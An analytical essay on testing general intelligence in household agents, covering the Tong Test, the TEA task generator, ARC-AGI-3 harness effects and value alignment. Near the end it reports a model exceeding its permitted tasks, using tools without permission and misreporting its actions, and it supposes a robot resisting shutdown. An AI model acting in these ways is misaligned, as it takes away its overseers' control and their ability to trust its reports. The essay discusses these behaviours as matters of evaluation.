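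Even when the range of tasks is infinite, the weights can make a score depend mostly on a few simple ones. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

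Which environments count as simple also depends on the programming language used to describe them. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language lengthens the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount. But if that amount were ten bits, an environment's weight could change by a factor of 1,024, which matters a lot when a few short programs dominate the sum. Legg and Joel Veness later tried to turn the measure into a usable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). According to Thórisson and colleagues, the minimal programming language used in that test cannot easily generate complex, structured environments. It would be very unlikely to produce a household with a crying baby, for example.

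Hernández-Orallo and Dowe make their own test practical by using a finite sample of environments and limiting the number of actions in each. They replace K with a computable measure, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. They also exclude environments in which the agent's choices stop affecting its rewards, and adjust the rewards so that an agent acting at random scores 0 on average.

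One of their examples shows what this adjustment does. A robot faces three cells, each with a button. One cell contains a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1 point, pressing the black ball's loses 1, and pressing the empty cell's button does nothing. The balls move between turns, but the first cell contains the white ball half the time and never contains the black one. A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, one that always presses the first button averages 0.5, and one that has learned to look for the white ball would average 1. The score therefore distinguishes between luck, a crude habit and an understanding of the rule.

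The test starts with very simple environments and very little time. It makes the environments harder when the agent succeeds and easier when it fails, and allows more time as it goes on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop at any moment and have an estimate of the agent's intelligence. Adapting the difficulty reduces the influence of the simplest environments, but someone still has to choose the language that generates the environments.

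Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend their test for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials, so they avoid tasks that suit one species. The Tong Test instead samples tasks from human domestic life. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their measure might not give people very high scores, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A test for household helpers can reasonably use only domestic tasks, but success on it would not show that an agent could cope in a world with different rules.

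### Variety as something an observer can learn

Research on open-ended systems, which keep producing new and interesting things, offers a way to distinguish variety from number. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine an observer who studies a system's products in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and let E mean the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

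Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that, whatever the observer knows so far, something even harder to predict will come later. Learnability means that seeing more products improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random noise is learnable at first, because the observer can work out that all patterns are equally likely, but after that it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it remains novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Endless addition problems, like the noise, stop being novel once the observer has learned to add.

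The result depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would find nothing new in them, but an engineering student would find them novel and learnable.

A large number of tasks may not be enough to keep an agent gaining new abilities. XLand2, a simulated 3D world for training agents, has 25 billion possible task variants. An agent called AdA kept gaining new abilities there, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They also expect POET, a system that evolves terrains together with agents to cross them, to stop producing anything new once the agents can cross every terrain its settings allow.

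The Tong Test's generator might have the same problem, because it builds scenes from a stock of objects and fluents that people have to create. Designers could keep adding to this stock. The human participants that Peng and colleagues want to include could also help, since people do things designers don't anticipate.

Even a generator that meets both conditions may miss important tasks. It could produce ever more ingenious stacking puzzles and never produce a task that involves a crying baby. Hughes and colleagues recognise a similar danger in very broad fields, where an open-ended system might pursue obscure theorems or useless proteins.

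### Generating 87,876 tasks from ten scenes

In February 2026, He, Yang and colleagues, including Peng and Zhu, described a working task generator called TEA in *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents*. They wanted to test an agent in the particular home where it would work, without bringing in outside objects or starting from existing tasks.

Like the Tong Test, TEA defines a task by its initial and final states, but it represents each state as a small graph. The nodes are things such as objects, scenes and agents, the links are relations between them, and both can have attributes. In a classification task, the initial state is an object with a picture, and the final state adds a label. Classification can therefore be defined in the same way as filling a cup, even though it requires no physical action and changes only the information about the object.

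TEA begins with no tasks. The agent walks around a scene at random while the simulator records images and the labels and positions of objects. Fixed rules turn these records into tasks such as counting, and a model that takes both images and text writes the instructions for other tasks, such as finding an object. The agent then carries out some of the tasks that involve moving around, which produces new records and leads to new tasks. To keep the process manageable, a filter sorts the tasks into five groups by similarity and chooses one from each. The agent doesn't choose its own goals, an ability that is a separate criterion of the Tong Test.

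In a second stage, TEA makes new tasks from the graphs of old ones. It can reuse part of a graph, for example by taking the simpler task of naming an object from a task that asks where the object is and what it is called. It can also exchange nodes between graphs. For example, replacing an object's name with its picture turns "find the object with this name" into "find the object shown in this picture".

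He and colleagues ran two cycles in ten scenes and obtained 87,876 tasks, or nearly 8,800 per scene. They list ten types of task, including three kinds of counting and two kinds of navigation. People checked a random tenth of the 848-task test set. They judged all the tasks in this sample valid, 90.8% useful for help at home, and 84.9% closely related to daily routines.

To measure repetition, He and colleagues use the Maximum Independent Ratio, or MIR. A program first gives each pair of tasks a similarity score based on their images, instructions and labels. It then finds the largest group in which no two tasks have a similarity above 0.8:

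MIR = number of tasks in that group ÷ total number of tasks

Suppose a set has three tasks, A, B and C. The similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.85 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C. The largest acceptable group is A and C, so the MIR is 2/3.

In one of the ten scenes, only 11 of the 86 tasks GPT-4o wrote without TEA were non-redundant, an MIR of 0.13. With TEA, 53 of 86 were non-redundant, an MIR of 0.62. The average MIR over the ten scenes rose less, from 0.31 to 0.54. Both versions used the same initial images and prompts. TEA also did better with three other models. About three quarters of the non-redundant tasks from the second stage added something to the existing tasks.

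These figures cover only tasks whose instructions came from a model, not all 87,876. A high ratio can also come from a very small set, such as one set of six tasks in the second cycle that had a perfect MIR of 1. More importantly, the MIR shows that TEA reduces repetition but not how many different abilities its tasks require, because it measures how different tasks look. Naming an apple in a kitchen and naming a lamp in a bedroom involve different pictures and words, but both test whether the agent can name objects.

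### Scores for people and models

He and colleagues tested eight models and seven people on the 848 tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 for seven types of task.

| Task type | People | o3 | GPT-5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in the room | 84.8 | 81.0 | 65.7 | 81.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Counting reflections in mirrors | 83.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 98.0 (o3) |
| Checking whether an object is in view | 62.4 | 43.6 | 48.7 | 49.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
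| Naming an object | 74.5 | 42.0 | 40.6 | 42.0 (o3) |
| Locating an object | 49.1 | 37.0 | 31.7 | 43.7 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Counting patterns | 80.4 | 78.4 | 70.1 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Identifying relations between objects | 89.0 | 94.0 | 80.5 | 94.0 (o3) |

People did much better than the models at naming objects and at judging whether an object was in view. He and colleagues conclude that basic perception is still difficult for these models, even though they do well on public benchmarks. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

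The leaderboard in BIGAI's *General Testing* gives people a total of 74.74, o3 67.70 and GPT-5 60.76. Each total is the plain average of scores on seven types of task, none of which requires the model to move around or handle anything. He et al. ran 100 navigation tasks separately, with only two models because of the computing required. GPT-4o found the target within ten steps in 62% of the tasks and o1 in 38%. GPT-4o sometimes walked towards a reflection in a mirror, while o1 often moved away from a target it had already seen.

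The human total is surprisingly low for ordinary household scenes, partly because of the scoring. The score for locating an object is the area shared by the marked region and the correct one, divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size that is off to one side by a quarter of its width gets only 60, so a human score of 49.1 doesn't mean that people failed to find half the objects.

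People also misunderstood some questions. In the mirror tasks, many participants counted the real objects instead of the reflections, even when there was no mirror. Most scenes had no mirrors, so a program that always answered "zero" would have done well. The models' advantage on these tasks may show little more than that they followed the instructions more literally.

The in-view task may have a more serious problem. All eight models scored below 50, which is about what guessing would score if the questions had yes-or-no answers, as the published example suggests. Scores below chance usually come from a misunderstanding or faulty answers, not simply a lack of ability. The people who checked the tasks called them valid, but the wording could still be unclear or the scoring rule flawed.

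The human score of 74.74 is therefore a poor estimate of how well people can see and understand a room, because it also reflects misread questions, strict scoring and possibly faulty items, and it comes from only seven people. A model that scored 80 would not necessarily understand the room better than people do. Testers could make the comparison more informative by having more people answer each question and examining the questions on which careful people disagree.

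### Choosing which tasks to run

Peng and colleagues concede that nobody can run infinitely many tasks for each agent, so they propose testing a finite number that represent different combinations of abilities and values. Using a finite number is a minor problem, as it is for an opinion poll. If an agent succeeds at 75% of 1,000 tasks drawn at random, the margin of error is only about three percentage points. But that margin is for the agent's average success rate given the probabilities with which the generator picks each kind of task, and Peng and colleagues do not specify those probabilities.

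The gap between people and models on the leaderboard depends on which task types are included and how much weight each gets. People lead o3 by 7.0 points when all seven types count equally. Their lead would be 10.7 points without the mirror tasks and 2.8 without the naming tasks. If the mirror tasks counted five times as much as each of the others, the same results would put o3 first, with 78.7 to the people's 77.7.

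Even sampling tasks as often as they occur in real homes would not settle how much each kind of task should count. Suppose a robot succeeds at 95% of routine chores and 20% of emergencies. It scores about 94% if one task in 100 is an emergency, but 57.5% if half are. The first figure is a better guide to how often the robot will succeed on an ordinary day, but a family with a baby might care more about the second.

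## Whether an agent sets its own tasks

The task generator built by He and colleagues produced nearly 88,000 tasks, but no agent chose any of them. Peng and colleagues want an AGI to act on a "purpose" of its own and know what to do next when nobody has told it. Several quite different abilities fit that description, and a test of one may reveal little about the others.

### Given, inferred and chosen goals

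In the simplest case, an agent carries out a task that someone gives it. For example, a person tells a robot to put the cup in the sink, and it does. The counting tasks by He and colleagues are of this kind.

An agent may also have to derive subgoals from the goal it receives. For example, a robot asked to make tea must work out that it needs to fill the kettle and find a clean cup. SWE-bench Verified tests this ability, because a model repairing a program must decide for itself which files to read and what to change.

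Sometimes a goal exists but nobody states it, so the agent has to infer it. For example, a robot might see a woman with her arms full of laundry walking towards a closed door, and open it for her. The robot could be wrong about what she wants, since she may be about to put the laundry down. ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games without instructions, tests whether a system can infer goals.

Choosing a goal is different from discovering one that someone already has. Suppose the family is on holiday, the house is clean, and the robot starts learning to recognise the birds in the garden. Nobody had even an unspoken wish for this, so the robot had no existing goal to discover. A tester can observe such choices only by leaving an agent to itself.

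Most of Peng and colleagues' examples involve goals that people have but haven't stated, rather than goals the agent chooses for itself. The parents of a crying baby want someone to comfort it, and the owner of a cup near the edge of a table doesn't want the cup to break. A robot that was good at guessing people's wishes could handle both situations without having any goals of its own.

Hawkins treats agency as a matter of degree. At the low level, a tester names the problem and describes what the solution should include. At the medium level, the tester names only the type of problem. At the high level, the tester names a general field and asks the system to find and solve problems in it. For example, a system with low agency could write a textbook on a subject the tester names, while one with high agency would identify which subjects lack textbooks in which languages and write the missing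 ones. Even then, the system looks for problems because a person asked it to. Hawkins' human example of high agency, the head of a research group, also has an outside incentive, because the group needs results that attract grants.

### How machines generate goals

Peng and colleagues cite research on curiosity as a promising route to self-driven agents, including work by Deepak Pathak and colleagues from 2017. In that work, an agent predicts what will follow each of its actions and earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. In simplified form:

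curiosity reward = (difference between prediction and observation)²

Suppose the agent opens a drawer, expecting it to be empty, and finds a ball. Its prediction error is large, so its reward is too. After the agent has opened the drawer several times, it predicts the ball correctly and earns almost no reward, which gives it a reason to try something else.

Such an agent could get stuck watching leaves move in the wind, because it would never predict them exactly and would keep earning rewards. Pathak and colleagues therefore have the agent predict a compressed description of what it sees. The agent learns this description by working out which of its actions led from one image to the next. The description tends to leave out things that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the leaves.

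Curiosity rewards an agent for exploring but does not give it a definite goal. An "autotelic" agent, named from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", selects a definite goal, tries to reach it, checks whether it has succeeded, and learns from the result. Each goal consists of a description, such as "the ball is in the box", and a way of measuring success. Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed these agents in 2022.

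The agent also needs a way to decide which goal to practise. One method is to prefer the goals at which it is improving fastest. Suppose its success rate has stayed at 95% for stacking two blocks and at 0% for stacking ten, but has risen from 20% to 35% for stacking four. It would practise stacking four, since it would learn little from the other two goals, which are currently too easy or too hard.

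The Tong Test's idea that tasks come from values is closer to the desire-driven agent that Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Their agent uses a language model and spends its days in a simulation described in text. It has human-like desires, such as the desire for company, and no assigned task. At each step it:

1. assesses how well its current situation satisfies its desires;
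2. proposes several activities;
3. judges how each activity would affect its desires;
4. carries out the one that suits them best, then starts again from the new situation.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent rates its satisfaction at 2 out of 10 for food, 5 for company and 7 for rest. It can nap, which would raise rest to 9, or have dinner with a friend, which would raise food to 8 and company to 7. It chooses dinner because that adds eight points in total and the nap adds two.

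In all three approaches, people supply the source of the agent's goals, such as a reward for surprise, a range of possible goals or a list of desires. The goals can still be the agent's own, since people don't choose to feel hungry either but still decide for themselves what to cook. It is fairer to require only that the agent turn a general drive into specific tasks that nobody gave it. The desire-driven agent does this within the limits of its list, though its human-like days don't show that it wants anything the way a person does.

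### What language models do without a task

Ordinary language models don't have an explicit list of desires. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six of them without a task to see what they would do. A language model produces output only when software sends it input, so the experiment needed a harness to keep each model running. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

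Szeider's harness restarted the model after each response and gave it the note it had written to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It could not run code. Each of the six models completed three runs of ten cycles.

All 18 runs showed organised activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns. In seven runs, the model set itself a project. In one run, OpenAI's o3 started from the behaviour of ants and then designed an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark routes to avoid. The model wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it worked through the code instead and found four faults.

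In four other runs, the models experimented on themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its stored description of itself. It then changed the experiment to predict only the general type of action. The remaining seven runs were philosophical. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced, and applied the puzzle to its own identity.

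All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Opus were philosophical, while Grok 4 showed each pattern once. Szeider set the models to vary their output very little, which may partly explain why runs of the same model were alike. But Grok had the lowest possible setting and still behaved differently each time, so the setting can't be the whole explanation.

These results show that language models can pick a specific topic and work on it for some time. They are weaker evidence that the models would start anything on their own. Szeider told the model that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. A model that invented a project was therefore following an instruction. The harness also made it hard for the model to do nothing, because every response led to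 another cycle.

The operator sometimes added to the instructions. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator said the experiment was about what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. Gemini then chose emergence as its first topic, which looks more like a response to a hint than an independent choice.

Szeider attributes the behaviour mainly to training on human writing and does not claim that the models are conscious. No model asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its session, although ten cycles with so few tools gave them little opportunity. A useful follow-up would change only the prompt, telling models that they may stop at any time. If they still began projects, the case for initiative would be stronger.

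### Games whose aim the player has to discover

François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by the efficiency of learning, later helped found the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's newest test comes closer to self-set tasks than his earlier grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games don't explain the controls, the rules or what counts as winning.

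The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on knowing, for example, that keys open doors. The first level is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Except for some first levels, the designers rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The foundation names goal-setting as one of the four abilities the games test, alongside exploration, modelling and planning, and defines it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. But the official prompt for AI models began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers have already fixed what counts as winning in each game, and the model has to find out what it is. A player who instead chose to arrange the coloured cells into a pleasing pattern would score zero, despite having set its own goal. The foundation's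 earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), used the term "goal acquisition", which suits the test better.

The foundation's handling of human players is another example of this. It paid members of the public at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. A few rushed, giving up on difficult games to try more of the easy ones. They had apparently adopted a goal of their own, perhaps to collect more bonuses, and the foundation excluded their sessions from the analysis. Excluding them was reasonable for measuring how well people solve the games, but it would not suit a study of how people choose goals.

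Scores depend on how many actions a player needs. For each level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 25%, and one who takes 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. An unfinished level scores zero.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person would not necessarily complete them all. The baseline comes only from people who finished the level and reflects slightly better than average performance among them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score about 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but one would expect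 this scoring method to produce an average well below 100%.

### The same model in different harnesses

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%. The foundation kept its official harness minimal because a harness can contain strategies devised by people. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the official harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with both.

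OpenAI then pointed out a different problem. The official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, had to work out afresh at each turn what was happening in the game. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Neither change gave the model any information about the games.

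| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, which the foundation keeps off the internet, so scores on the two sets are not comparable. Scores also depend on the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

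ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the last two rows. Between moves, the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with extra reasoning turned off, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

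*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a different description of a game, or the removal of its images, as a new test environment even if the game stays the same. By that strict definition, 62.7% and 99.9% measure different things. The Standard figure is better for comparing companies' models, while the other better shows what Astra can do with the memory its developers intended it to have.

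Under either harness, Astra did far better than any model had in March. In one set of runs with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. The results show that an AI system can work out an unstated aim in an unfamiliar setting, at least when the setting is a small, predictable game. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It describes the games' goals as "closed-ended", and the results don't show what Astra would do if there were nothing to win.

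### Watching an agent in a room without instructions

Peng and colleagues want to test whether an agent sets its own tasks by placing it in a simulated room with no clear task and watching whether it creates one. BIGAI now lists "autonomy testing" as part of its evaluation system. Testers are to judge how good the agent's self-defined tasks are and whether it completes them. The institute's public leaderboards rank models on other household tests, so they don't yet provide evidence about whether agents can do this.

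Such a test has to give a language model at least a description of its situation and the actions it can take. If the description includes "you are a home helper", it supplies a goal, and an agent that moves the cup away from the edge is pursuing that goal rather than setting its own task. In Peng and colleagues' own example, the AGI's role is to serve a household.

Less obvious hints can have the same effect. The Tong Test platform would use built-in models to supply abilities that a system lacks, such as vision. If one of these models describes the room to a text-only system and mentions "a cup dangerously close to the edge", the system has little left to notice for itself. A capable agent may also recognise that someone has arranged the room as a test. It could then infer that the tester wants the cup moved, which would again be inferring a goal.

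Testers could measure the influence of instructions by repeating the test in the same room with different prompts. Suppose an agent moves the cup in 90% of trials when the prompt calls it a home helper, and in 10% when the prompt says only that it is in a room. Most of its apparent initiative would then come from the role it was given. Some people might also act according to their role, since a guest is less likely than a cleaner to rearrange a stranger's table.

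Doing nothing may also be the right choice. The owner might have put the cup near the edge to photograph it, or tidying the room might make noise and wake a sleeping child. If every room contains something to fix, an agent that constantly moves things will get a high score. A fair test also needs rooms that should be left alone, where an agent that moves every cup it sees would fail.

An agent may take the right action only out of habit. Testers can investigate this by blocking the usual solution, for example by preventing the agent from lifting the cup. An agent with a purpose should then try other ways of reaching the same result, such as putting a cushion under the cup or warning somebody, while one with a simple habit should repeat the same movement even when it is useless. This test would not separate the two perfectly, because training can also produce a habit of trying something else.

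Finally, graders have to decide which goals count. A four-year-old alone in the room might ignore the cup and draw on the wall. The child chose that task but would fail if the score depended on protecting the cup. If any activity were enough, a robot that only counted floor tiles would pass. Peng and colleagues want to see whether self-generated tasks express particular values, such as safety, so their score would combine initiative and agreement with those values. Reporting the two separately would be more informative, because an agent can have either without the other.

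### A system that only answers questions

Whether general intelligence requires self-set tasks is a separate issue from how to measure them. A hypothetical system might answer any question a person could answer, and many that nobody can. It might prove new theorems, diagnose rare diseases, and explain how to calm a particular baby, yet do nothing until someone asks it a question.

It would seem odd to deny that this system is generally intelligent. If an injury took away all of a mathematician's initiative but left her able to answer every question as well as before, her friends would say she had lost her motivation but was still as intelligent as ever.

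Someone who agrees with Peng and colleagues could reply that asking the right question is often the hardest part of a problem. Somebody has to notice the cup before anyone can ask what to do about it, and a scientist's most valuable contribution may be to see that an accepted result needs explaining. On this view, the people who ask the questions provide part of the system's intelligence. Hawkins makes the related argument that a system that depends on human thinking may not be a complete mind, and that one needing detailed supervision offers little economic advantage.

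But the imagined system can answer questions about what to ask. Someone could show it the room and ask, "What here is worth doing?" If it can answer any question, it will mention the cup. A short program could ask it this question every minute and pass the answer to a robot. The combined system would set its own tasks, even though the program added no knowledge or reasoning. Szeider's harness works roughly this way.

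The thought experiment therefore separates the ability to identify worthwhile tasks from the tendency to start them without being asked. General intelligence plausibly requires the ability, since a system that could never tell what was worth doing would have a serious gap in its understanding. The tendency seems to depend on how people set the system up, and some definitions of general intelligence leave it out.

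This conclusion applies less strongly to systems that have to act quickly. In a house with small children, or after an earthquake, there may be no time for anyone to ask a question. That is a good reason to want household and rescue robots to take initiative, but the reason comes from what those robots are for.

### Initiative and permission

AI companies have lately worried more about agents that do too much. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests, it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

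Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult work and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits.

Progress in one model does not guarantee progress in the next. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* described a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it covered one kind of overreach. GPT-6.1 Astra then fell short of the company's standard. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, later named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model,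 so OpenAI continued the series.

GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly went too far in pursuing tasks that people gave it, for instance by using outside tools without permission. The fault was in how it derived subgoals, not in inventing its own goals. An agent can overreach without having any purposes of its own, and one that chooses its own projects could still keep within strict limits. So requiring an agent to set its own tasks does not strictly contradict requiring it to obey limits.

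In practice the two often conflict, because the same behaviour can count as initiative in one test and overreach in another. A household agent that throws away spoiled food without being asked might score well on the Tong Test, but if an office agent deleted old files without being asked, its developers would probably treat that as a fault. Peng and colleagues recognise this danger and call for separate systems that limit the tasks an AGI can generate and carry out.

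As agents run for longer, companies will have to decide how much initiative to allow them. In *AI #188*, thezvi noted that OpenAI announced Dots, an always-on agent based on GPT-6.1 Astra, at about the time it cancelled Astra. The developers of an always-on agent have to decide what it may start between requests.

A test could measure both initiative and restraint by including problems the agent may fix, problems it should only report, and things it should leave alone. Suppose one agent deals with nine out of ten hazards but exceeds its permission in four out of ten other scenes, while a second deals with six of the hazards and never exceeds its permission. Combining these results into a single score would hide this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between the agents.

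Asking first is often a sensible compromise. An agent that notices the cup and says, "Shall I move that?" takes the initiative but leaves the decision to its owner. This fails when a child is already pulling the cup off the table, so somebody has to decide in advance which emergencies justify acting without permission.

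## Value alignment as a criterion and as a measurement

An agent must prefer some results to others in order to choose its own tasks. The Tong Test's criterion of value alignment requires more than such preferences, and it combines several claims that need different kinds of support.

### What the criterion claims

An agent left alone in a room could wash a cup, read the newspaper or count the floor tiles. Without preferences it would have no reason to choose one over another, so an agent that sets its own tasks needs values of some kind. This is hard to dispute unless the agent chooses at random, but the requirement is weak. A curious agent meets it by preferring surprise, and an agent that cared only about counting tiles would meet it too.

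Peng and colleagues also want the agent's values to agree with human values. This is a claim about what people ought to build, and they support it with two practical arguments. The first is that people will trust an agent in their home only if they expect it to follow society's rules and morals, however skilful it is. The second is that an agent whose values have the same basic dimensions as human values could learn what people prefer from limited contact with them. It would already know that people can care about tidiness, for example, and would only have to learn how much a particular family does.

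The paper makes a stronger claim when it lists value alignment among the basic features of AGI, because this means that a system without matching values is not generally intelligent. It denies that the language models of 2023 were AGI partly because they could not generate tasks from a value system aligned with human society's. Neither practical argument supports the stronger claim. A burglar's values make him unsafe to have in the house without making him less intelligent.

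### Preferences and expected reward

The word "value" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. There it means the reward that the program can expect from a given state:

V^π(s) = expected total of future rewards from state s, if the agent follows policy π

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each patch of dirt it removes and enters a room with ten patches. The room might have a value of 10 for a working robot and 3 for one with a broken wheel, although the dirt and the reward per patch are the same for both.

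The values Peng and colleagues mean, such as liking tidiness or preferring blue to red, do not depend on a task or on the agent's skill.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a liking for tidiness corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward determines what counts as good, and the value only predicts how much of that good the agent will get. If a programmer rewarded an agent for tidiness in every situation it met, the agent would have something very like a lasting preference. The remaining difference is scope, since most rewards cover a single game or job, and the Tong Test's values would have to cover an agent's whole life.

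Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, describe an agent of this kind, which BIGAI and its partner universities built. Their agent, ValuePlanner, lives in a simulated home and has no task. It has seven values, including achievement, pleasure and "stewardship", which means looking after the home. The agent tries to maximise its value gain:

value gain = sum over all steps of (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇)

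Each g is how much a step advances one of the values, and each w is how much the agent cares about that value. Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 5 to stewardship and playing a game adds 4 to pleasure. An agent that weights stewardship at 0.8 and pleasure at 0.2 gains 4.0 from cleaning and 0.8 from the game, so it cleans. If the weights are swapped, it gains 1.0 from cleaning and 3.2 from the game, so it plays.

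This formula adds up numbers over time, much as reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Zhang and colleagues point to two differences. They calculate the gain afterwards, from what the agent did, and they keep what happened separate from the weights, which represent how much the agent cares about it. A tester can therefore give the same agent a new personality by changing only the weights.

### Five levels of value

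The Tong Test arranges values in five levels, from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. Peng and colleagues took the idea from three theories in psychology. In 1943 Abraham Maslow described a hierarchy of needs, from bodily needs and safety through love and esteem to self-fulfilment. In 1969 Clayton Alderfer reduced this to existence, relatedness and growth. Shalom Schwartz later identified ten basic kinds of value, including security, achievement and benevolence.

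Maslow's theory supports levels better than Schwartz's, because it has a definite order. Schwartz's describes which values fit together and which conflict. Someone who wants excitement will often have to give up some security, but neither value is at a higher level than the other. An agent that went from caring about security to caring about excitement would therefore not have moved up a level.

Levels are easier to interpret for abilities than for values, because a level of ability can mean difficulty. Peng and colleagues rate cleaning a table at level 3 for motor skill and level 2 for value. The motor rating means that the task needs fairly good control of the hands. The value rating is less clear, since it cannot mean that tidiness is hard to want. It might mean that wanting tidiness requires understanding other people, but then the scale partly measures social understanding, which is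 an ability.

The lowest level, which includes survival, raises another problem. A robot might reasonably look for a charger when its battery runs low, but one that valued its survival as strongly as people do might resist its owner's attempts to switch it off. So it is not obvious that people should want a machine to match human values in every dimension. Peng and colleagues themselves suggest giving an agent a high value for human safety in particular.

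The highest level can only be tested in a world with other people. When Zhang and colleagues adapted Schwartz's ten values to an agent living alone, they left out power, tradition and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). They also merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship, because the agent had nobody to be kind to and no society to conform to. That was sensible for their experiment, but a test in such a home could not measure group values.

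### High ability with harmful aims

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He saw no contradiction in a superhumanly intelligent machine that wanted only to make paperclips or to count the grains of sand on an island. The thesis allows for exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

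If Bostrom is right, good values are not part of intelligence, and including them in the definition of AGI could do harm. Suppose a system can design drugs, run a company and manage a household, but aims to seize control of a country's power grid. It would not be AGI under the Tong Test's criterion, so a law that used this criterion and required inspectors to examine every AGI would not cover it. A test that reported only "not AGI" would also not distinguish this system from a robot that could do none of those tasks.

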